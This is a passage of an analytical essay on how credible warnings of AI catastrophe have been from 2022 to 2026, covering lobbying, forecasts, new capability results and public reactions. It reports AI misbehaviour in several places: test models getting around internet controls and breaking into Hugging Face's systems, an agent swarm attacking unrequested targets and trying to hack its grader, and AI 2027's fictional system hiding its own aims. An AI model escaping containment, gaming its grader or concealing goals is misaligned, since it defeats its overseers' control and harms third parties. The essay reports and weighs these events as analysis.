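| Proposal | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023 | OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the remark |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and said the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Musk supported it |
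| Approval before release, May 2025 | Altman told the Senate that requiring it would be "disastrous" for America's lead |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI had asked Washington to override state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

SB 1047 is the most useful test. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and answer in court if they neglected these duties and the model caused a catastrophe. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill. It would have suited a company trying to keep out small rivals, because the burden fell on firms rich enough to bear it. Yet OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the Center's extinction statement,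 lobbied against it. OpenAI's stated reason was that such rules should be federal, although no such federal rules existed.

Some investors and start-ups opposed the bill too, fearing that liability would stop large companies from giving away models for others to build on. The concern about competition was real, but the largest company doing so was Meta, which had never joined the warnings.

The leading companies mostly fought the rules, so the record does not support the claim that they used fear of extinction to win rules against their rivals. It fits the more modest complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary* fairly well. OpenAI supported the idea of regulation but usually opposed it once a bill had been drafted. Anthropic is a partial exception, though it too weakened SB 1047 before partly endorsing it.

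### Present harms

The first work cited in the pause letter is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. Bender and Gebru both attacked the letter. Gebru said that one of the worst harms of these models came from claiming that they have "human-competitive intelligence". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, and that imagined extinction was not the real threat. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West said the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

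That June the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, answered them in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reply to someone who calls extinction too speculative to discuss, but the critics were also complaining about attention, which is limited.

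Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction uses it up. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all:

- 3,000 Americans in February 2024
- 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May 2024
- 4,800 Americans in June 2024

Each group except the control read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

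The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably make people care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points.

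One result went the other way: in the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for about three to look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. After they corrected for this, the result's p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Chance is the likelier explanation, but the paper's title is firmer than its summary, in which they conclude that the evidence for distraction is not consistent.

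The study doesn't settle the matter, although the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as if it does. It shows only how individuals respond over a few minutes to reading five headlines. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

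The evidence about institutions is patchy and mixed. Sharma observes that Biden's order, one of the longest ever issued, never mentions emotion detection. It did, however, deal with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, so at least some legislators were not swayed by such fears. In the month before California's governor decided on SB 1047, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes.

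It is also unclear how much attention warnings of extinction attract. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers want to mobilise the public on AI, so they would have had reason to prefer the extinction message if it had worked.

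### Losing ground

The first setback came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of recklessness, but many in the industry saw the affair as a bungled coup by people worried about AI safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller model used in a hospital or a power grid might do more harm. He said this would give the public a false sense of security. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He did not argue that catastrophe was impossible or far off. Members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi, had urged a veto, and the companies had lobbied hard.

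Doubts about the technology itself came about six weeks later. On 9 November *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and Bloomberg soon described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The scaling formula that OpenAI had published in 2020 gives some idea why this was always likely. Because its exponent is only 0.076, cutting the loss by a fifth takes a network

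(1 / 0.8)^(1 / 0.076) ≈ 19

times larger. Cutting it by another fifth takes one 19 times larger again, or about 350 times the original. The formula also assumes enough text to learn from, and the laboratories were running short of it.

Marcus and other sceptics said that they had predicted this. But the laboratories had found another way to use computing power, which was to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. In December OpenAI announced o3, which solved about 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had managed about 2 percent. The reports of slowing had been accurate about one method, but they gave a misleading picture of the field as a whole. Opponents of regulation used them as a talking point for some weeks, though it is hard to find a government decision that depended on them.

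Politics did far more damage. Donald Trump won the presidential election four days before the first report of a slowdown, and revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, apparently at low cost. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

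The successor to the Bletchley summit, called the AI Action Summit, met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. President Macron used it to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain gave among its reasons that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which kept the same staff but put more emphasis on crime and weapons.

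Nobody at the Paris summit seems to have thought AI was a fad. Vance and Macron wanted more of it because they expected it to be powerful and feared that somebody else would get it first. The hypothesis that warnings gain and lose credibility along with the field fits 2023 well but 2025 poorly, when investment and expectations were still rising but governments gave the warnings less credence. In the 1960s, Wiener's friends could hope that generals would want to know what their machines might do. By 2025, several governments had come to treat their belief in very capable machines as a reason to hurry.

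The people warning about AI risk had not lost comparable credibility among scientists. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, who had signed the pause letter, and both used the occasion to repeat their concerns.

### Two documents of April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was ready to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. On 3 April 2025 he and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional laboratory called OpenBrain. By March 2027 the laboratory's AI programs are better at programming than any human, and research on AI methods moves four times as fast as people alone could manage, rising to 50 times by September. The newest system has learned to pursue and hide its own aims, and its overseers find signs that make them suspicious. In one ending the company continues because China is only a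 few months behind, and by 2030 the machines have killed nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and regains control of its AI, which leaves a few people with enormous power.

This is Good's explosion with dates, job titles and a share price. The dates rested partly on work by METR, a research group that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In early 2025 the best model managed about one hour, and METR found that the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If H₀ is today's task length and d the doubling time in months, then after t months

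H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Getting from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is the middle of 2029. At four months each, the pace METR had seen most recently, it is the autumn of 2027. The choice of doubling time, based on a short trend, moves the date by nearly two years. Even then, a program that succeeds half the time on tidy tasks might not be able to run a laboratory. The forecasters knew how uncertain this was. Kokotajlo's own even-odds date was 2028 and his colleagues' were later, and they have since moved their dates in both directions, but the scenario's title, "AI 2027", gave a single year. Vance said in May that he had read the scenario, so the dramatic form did bring it readers that a range of probabilities might not have.

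Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" less than two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity but said this did not make it unimportant. They rejected the habit among utopians and doomsayers of treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it and changing how people work to use those products. The last step is slow. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but took about 40 years to gain much from them because they first had to rearrange their factories. Hospitals and banks have good reason to be slower still, and the law often requires them to be. If AI is adopted this slowly, it will change the economy over decades, and people will be able to learn from accidents along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people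 could keep control of capable systems with ordinary measures such as audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because that would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

Different evidence would have undermined each document. *AI 2027* depended on fast technical progress, and a year or two of disappointing models would have discredited its dates and probably, for many readers, its account of deceptive machines. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept rapid gains on every test, because their argument relied on institutions being slow rather than on the technology being weak. Their argument was weakest for the case at the centre of *AI 2027*, a laboratory that uses AI to speed up its own research. Such a laboratory is a single organisation with every incentive to adapt quickly, and it doesn't have to wait for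 hospitals or banks to adopt its product. If most of the acceleration happens inside it, slow adoption elsewhere would cause much less delay.

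## August 2025 to December 2026: a disappointing model, then rapid progress

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Sam Altman had told a podcaster that the model made him feel "useless", and many people expected a big step towards AGI. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but it had bugs, and many people found it worse for daily use. OpenAI also angered users by shutting off all its older models without warning, a decision it quickly reversed. A week after the release, Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and talk of a bubble continued through the autumn.

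By METR's measure, GPT-5 was doing rather well. Half the time it could finish tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, while the best model in February had managed about one hour. Going from 60 minutes to 137 is

log₂(137 / 60) ≈ 1.2 doublings

in five and a half months, or one doubling every 4.6 months, against a long-run average of seven. The margin of error was wide (roughly one to four and a half hours), so a single model can't establish the pace, but there was no sign of a stall. GPT-5 felt like a small step partly because OpenAI had already released the steps in between, such as o3, under other names.

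Officials in the White House drew the opposite conclusion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks argued that the pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the best models from several companies were performing about equally well. He was right about the models' performance, but *AI 2027* had predicted that progress would accelerate sharply in 2027, so the summer of 2025 could not refute it. One underwhelming model makes an early date somewhat less likely, but it is not evidence about what a much more capable machine would do.

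For an article that *MIT Technology Review* published in December, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety whether the setbacks had changed their minds. The article's opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." None of the prominent ones had stopped worrying. Stuart Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought AGI would be hugely important if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

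Russell's reply is accurate about his own argument, which never depended on a date, but less accurate about why people had started listening to it. Geoffrey Hinton began warning the public in 2023 because he no longer believed that the machines were decades away. Twenty people who have given their careers to a cause are unlikely to abandon it after four bad months, so their persistence is weak evidence that they were right. Their willingness to admit to longer timelines while officials were mocking them for short ones is better evidence of their honesty.

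### Support during the slump

In the months after GPT-5, risk warnings fared badly in Washington but surprisingly well elsewhere, so their credibility did not simply follow the standing of the field. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers in California to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, and it became a bestseller. In October, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

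This is weak evidence against the simple hypothesis, because enthusiasm for AI had faded somewhat that autumn but funding had not fallen. Companies were still building data centres as fast as they could. An AI winter, in which funding also collapsed, would have been a harder test.

### How a revised forecast became a retreat

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* moved later in the same months. Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date had been 2028 when the scenario came out. In November 2025 he gave it as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". At the end of December he and his co-authors published a new forecasting model, which had AI taking over programming several years later than the old one did.

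*The Guardian* reported the change in January 2026 under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers followed. The authors objected that the articles misstated both their earlier and current views. Readers could easily get the impression that Kokotajlo had firmly predicted the end of the world for 2027 and had now pushed back the date.

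A forecaster who changes a date when the evidence changes is doing the job properly, and a move of about two years is small compared with the uncertainty Kokotajlo had always stated. But AI 2027 had a single year in its title, and that year was earlier than most of its authors expected, so any honest account of their views was going to look like a retreat. The story's superhuman programmers do not arrive until March 2027, so by December 2026 even the scenario's own timeline had not yet ended.

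### The results of 2026

In July 2026 mathematicians learned that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map must reverse it everywhere. Somebody working with Anthropic's model Fable found a map that passes the test but cannot be reversed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. Sceptics had often complained that AI's successes were hard for outsiders to check, but this one can be checked with a few lines of algebra.

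In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When that tier opened in July 2025, a month before GPT-5's release, the best score was about 5 percent.

The third result matters most for the old argument about machines that build better machines. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

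How much faster such agents make a laboratory depends on what they leave undone. If they do a share f of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at the old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

With f at 46 percent, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The fourfold speed-up in *AI 2027* requires 75 percent, and the fiftyfold one requires 98 percent. The formula is too simple, because agents can also run experiments that nobody would have bothered with. Still, it shows why an agent that does half the work would fall far short of an explosion, and why automating the last few percent would matter so much.

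### Who changed their minds

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that all its contributors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a great deal. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

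AI Futures relied on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, more than on mathematics. This is the right kind of evidence for its question, but it is much harder to check than a counterexample in algebra, and the laboratory has reasons to want people to believe it.

Other forecasters were far more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before any of the results above. The question also set a high bar by asking about every such occupation, and Katja Grace's surveys found that rewording a question can move researchers' dates by decades. Even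 so, people who give about even odds for the end of 2027 and people who say 2050 plainly disagree about how fast AI will progress, not only about how to read the question.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued for treating AI as a normal technology, wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that it would automate AI research. They denied that this would necessarily lead to superintelligence, and still thought that people and institutions would determine how quickly AI had effects. A year earlier the White House had used slow progress to rebut the pessimists, but by November 2026 some of the pessimists' ablest critics no longer relied on that argument.

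### Mythos and the memory of GPT-2

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, many of them maintainers of widely used programs, so that they could repair their systems first. The flaws the model had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

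Critics recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages over nine months before reporting "no strong evidence of misuse". In both cases a company announced that its own product was dangerous, received enormous publicity and asked outsiders to trust its judgement. Anthropic's restriction did not last long. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class.

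The evidence was much better than in 2019, when OpenAI predicted that people might use GPT-2 to write spam and propaganda and nobody could test the prediction without releasing the model. Anthropic could point to flaws that programmers then had to fix. In July it reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halved the strength of its keys. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers had no stake in Anthropic's reputation and stood to damage their own, but they withdrew HAWK the next day.

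Anthropic also changed what it was withholding. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. This approach restricts access to the riskier capabilities instead of withholding the whole model, though it depends on the safeguards holding.

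Neither GPT-2 nor Mythos Preview was restricted for fear of a machine takeover. Mythos made that broader warning more credible indirectly, because after HAWK it was harder to argue that a laboratory that called its model dangerous must be exaggerating.

### An escape in July, a resignation in September

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a start-up that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own models had entered real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and in September it found a fourth. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on faulty operations. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar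 fight* that after the fourth case, the company put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the main stage of training models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked in the industry for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

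*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon considered the safety work at these companies too weak to withstand the pressure on it, but not fake. Researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. *Life* had attributed much the same reasoning to Marvin Minsky in 1970, with the Russians as the competitor.

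Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI's aims to match what people want), replied within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He also thought the risk from current systems was low. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes this qualification, but many other accounts left it out.

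Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that worry at AI companies generally increased with seniority. Paul Christiano said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. His team had trained programs on human preferences in 2017, and he later led safety work at the US government's AI testing centre. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the affair as a "doom loop".

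Coxon and Hubinger made two claims that readers often confused. The first was that people inside the laboratories really believe in the danger. Coxon was well placed to know this, and current employees confirmed it under their own names. The second was that the danger is as large as those people believe. Their testimony supports this second claim only as well as their reasons do, and a post on X has little room to explain them.

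### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged politicians to move faster. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. In an essay published on 12 September, he also wanted AI companies to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two causes for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed some of their number for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. The attempt to hack the grader is a small version of John McCarthy's 1972 speculation about a machine and its reward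 button.

The damage was minimal. Amodei's worry was that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
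- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023 and still thought it would have made little sense. In his view, the models of the time could not deceive, cheat or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that there was now something to study and that an extra year or two would be useful. In Michael Littman's analogy of airbags and cars, the car now exists. The 2023 signatories could fairly reply that they had wanted rules agreed before the models became dangerous, and that by Amodei's account the world was trying to agree on them afterwards.

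Amodei's warning is unusually exact about timing. If no swarm can do anything of the kind by September 2027, either he overestimated the pace or the precautions worked, and it may be hard to tell which.

Amodei followed it with a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The essay set out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and a "speed limit" to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly shares the fear, was irritated that Amodei opened by asserting that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

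### What the critics said

Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, defended Coxon against people who called him a political operative, and thought his post had usefully exposed what the laboratories believed. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that he had never seen anyone from that camp properly explain how a superintelligence that wanted people dead would manage to kill every one of them. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had made the best attempt, but found it unconvincing. This is a strong objection to a forecast about "all humans". It is weaker against the fear of losing control, because a machine could do irreparable harm while leaving billions of people alive, and Marcus himself expects superintelligence eventually.

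In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) wrote that Hubinger's 10 percent figure seemed "plucked out of thin air" and that journalists had not asked where it came from. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face incident, and Ball remarked that he could have made up that story himself.

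Ball is right that nobody can calculate such a figure from past cases. It is a degree of belief, and events will hardly test it. Suppose Hubinger says 10 percent, a sceptic says 0.1 percent, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The odds that Hubinger's figure was the better one change only by a factor of

0.90 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90

So a decade without catastrophe would reduce the forecaster's credibility relative to the sceptic's by a tenth, while if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be alive to credit him. People who want to judge such forecasters have to look at their shorter-range predictions or their reasons.

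Ball also objected that reports of the model having "gone rogue" obscured OpenAI's responsibility. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. In Ball's account of her view, the operators could have switched the agents off at any time, "had they been paying attention". Ball was right to hold OpenAI responsible, but that last phrase concedes more than Ball intended, since Norbert Wiener's objection to the off switch in 1960 was that somebody has to know when to use it.

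Security specialists took a position in between. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far were mostly security incidents and that better security was probably the most achievable first step. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less comfortable, saying that existing defences assume human attackers and that 10,000 agents working together will eventually "figure out a way".

Pull the Plug, a British campaign that organises marches against AI companies, published the bluntest version of the cry-wolf charge. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) listed technology executives' failed forecasts, from Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years to Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars within ten, and called the extinction warnings criti-hype. Some of these misses are good evidence that the executives forecast badly, but they are poor evidence about Hubinger and Coxon,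 who did not make those forecasts and had not yet named a date that had passed. Jones also said that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. That was too strong even in October, though the laboratories had reported AI doing part of the work of improving AI, not a runaway process.

In the essay, Jones calls the risk of rogue AI building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure serious, but objects that exaggeration makes people stop listening.

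### Extinction and the share price

Most of the critics suspected a commercial motive, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, said that a warning could be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because it implies that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can also handle email. Marcus thought that a decade of such talk had made the laboratories richer, whatever the speakers intended. In *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype* (2026), Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, made the harshest accusation, that the industry had talked about existential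 risk to make AI seem inevitable and to escape blame for the harm it was doing.

Coxon answered in an interview with Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger still worked there, but companies do not usually promote themselves by saying they have no plan for their central problem.

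The suspicion is more plausible in Amodei's case. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading firms agree to improve their products more slowly, each also spends less on racing, and newcomers may find it harder to catch up. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements, which is presumably why Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argued that money explained the proposal better than danger did. Money is a weaker explanation for the embedded evaluators, since they would reduce Anthropic's secrecy and embarrass it whether or not its rivals followed.

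Some investors thought the warnings were bad for business. Venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon's post could sink Anthropic's share sale, which was expected to value the company at $2.3 trillion (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). He and Serazio disagreed about whether such warnings help or hurt business.

Anthropic warned buyers of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its November share sale, and they still bought $81.3 billion worth at $83 a share. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, 19 November. What Palihapitiya feared didn't happen, but the sale doesn't show that Serazio was right either. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks, and investors may have bought the shares for Anthropic's fast-growing revenue and ignored the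 warning.

### Courts, presidents and voters

On 12 November, a week before the sale, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want the court to use California's law on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes statements by the companies' leaders about the threat to humanity.

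A suit is easy to file, and the court had not ruled by early December. But this one used the warnings in a new way. McNamee had argued that talk of extinction helps executives avoid responsibility, whereas these lawyers were quoting it to hold them responsible. If the suit makes progress, executives may give fewer warnings to avoid being quoted in a complaint, and the public may hear less about the risks from the people best placed to know about them.

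Governments also sounded different from the year before. In February 2025 JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. On 29 September Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House. Amodei cited both the progress and the accidents of that summer. Because they came at the same time, it is hard to say which affected officials more.

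Public opinion is harder to track across September because pollsters asked different people different questions. In a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, while the press was still discussing GPT-5's failings, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for that position, but other surveys had also found Americans wary of AI. Anthropic polled the public in August 2026 and found that only 39 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of its own staff who responded (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Many Americans evidently wanted superhuman AI restricted without being convinced that it would arrive soon.

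In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents of the data centres talked about electricity bills and water and air pollution. The votes show how unpopular the industry had become, but they are weak evidence that voters feared extinction.

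Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that into a written statement after the talks.

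## Should risk arguments depend on near-term capability claims?

After GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Stuart Russell said the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence". He was defending decoupling, which means arguing for concern without relying on claims about what AI will do in the next few years. This makes warnings somewhat less urgent but also less vulnerable to missed dates. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how badly people forecast AI and how much those giving the warnings are asking for.

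### Reasons to leave the dates out

A missed forecast date does not refute a conditional claim about what AI would do once built. I. J. Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine slipped repeatedly, but the delays were not evidence about what the machine would do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, count "if A, then B" as a valid prediction, because people who believe it expect a different future from those who don't.

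Preparation may also take decades. In a podcast interview, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an example from the Cold War (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, but neither could trust the other to do it. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half in the open, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord argues that people have ideas like this only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

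Russell draws a comparison with aliens. If astronomers picked up radio signals, saw a spaceship through their telescopes and worked out that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, adds that anyone who preferred to wait should be able to say what they would do and how long before the landing they would start, and that otherwise they are only procrastinating.

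Russell's alien comparison is a good answer to people who accept that the machines are coming but treat a distant date as a reason to do nothing. But his aliens are certain to arrive, and on a known date. If they had said only that they might come some day, a few astronomers would study the message and no government would change its budget. AI has been closer to that situation for most of its history.

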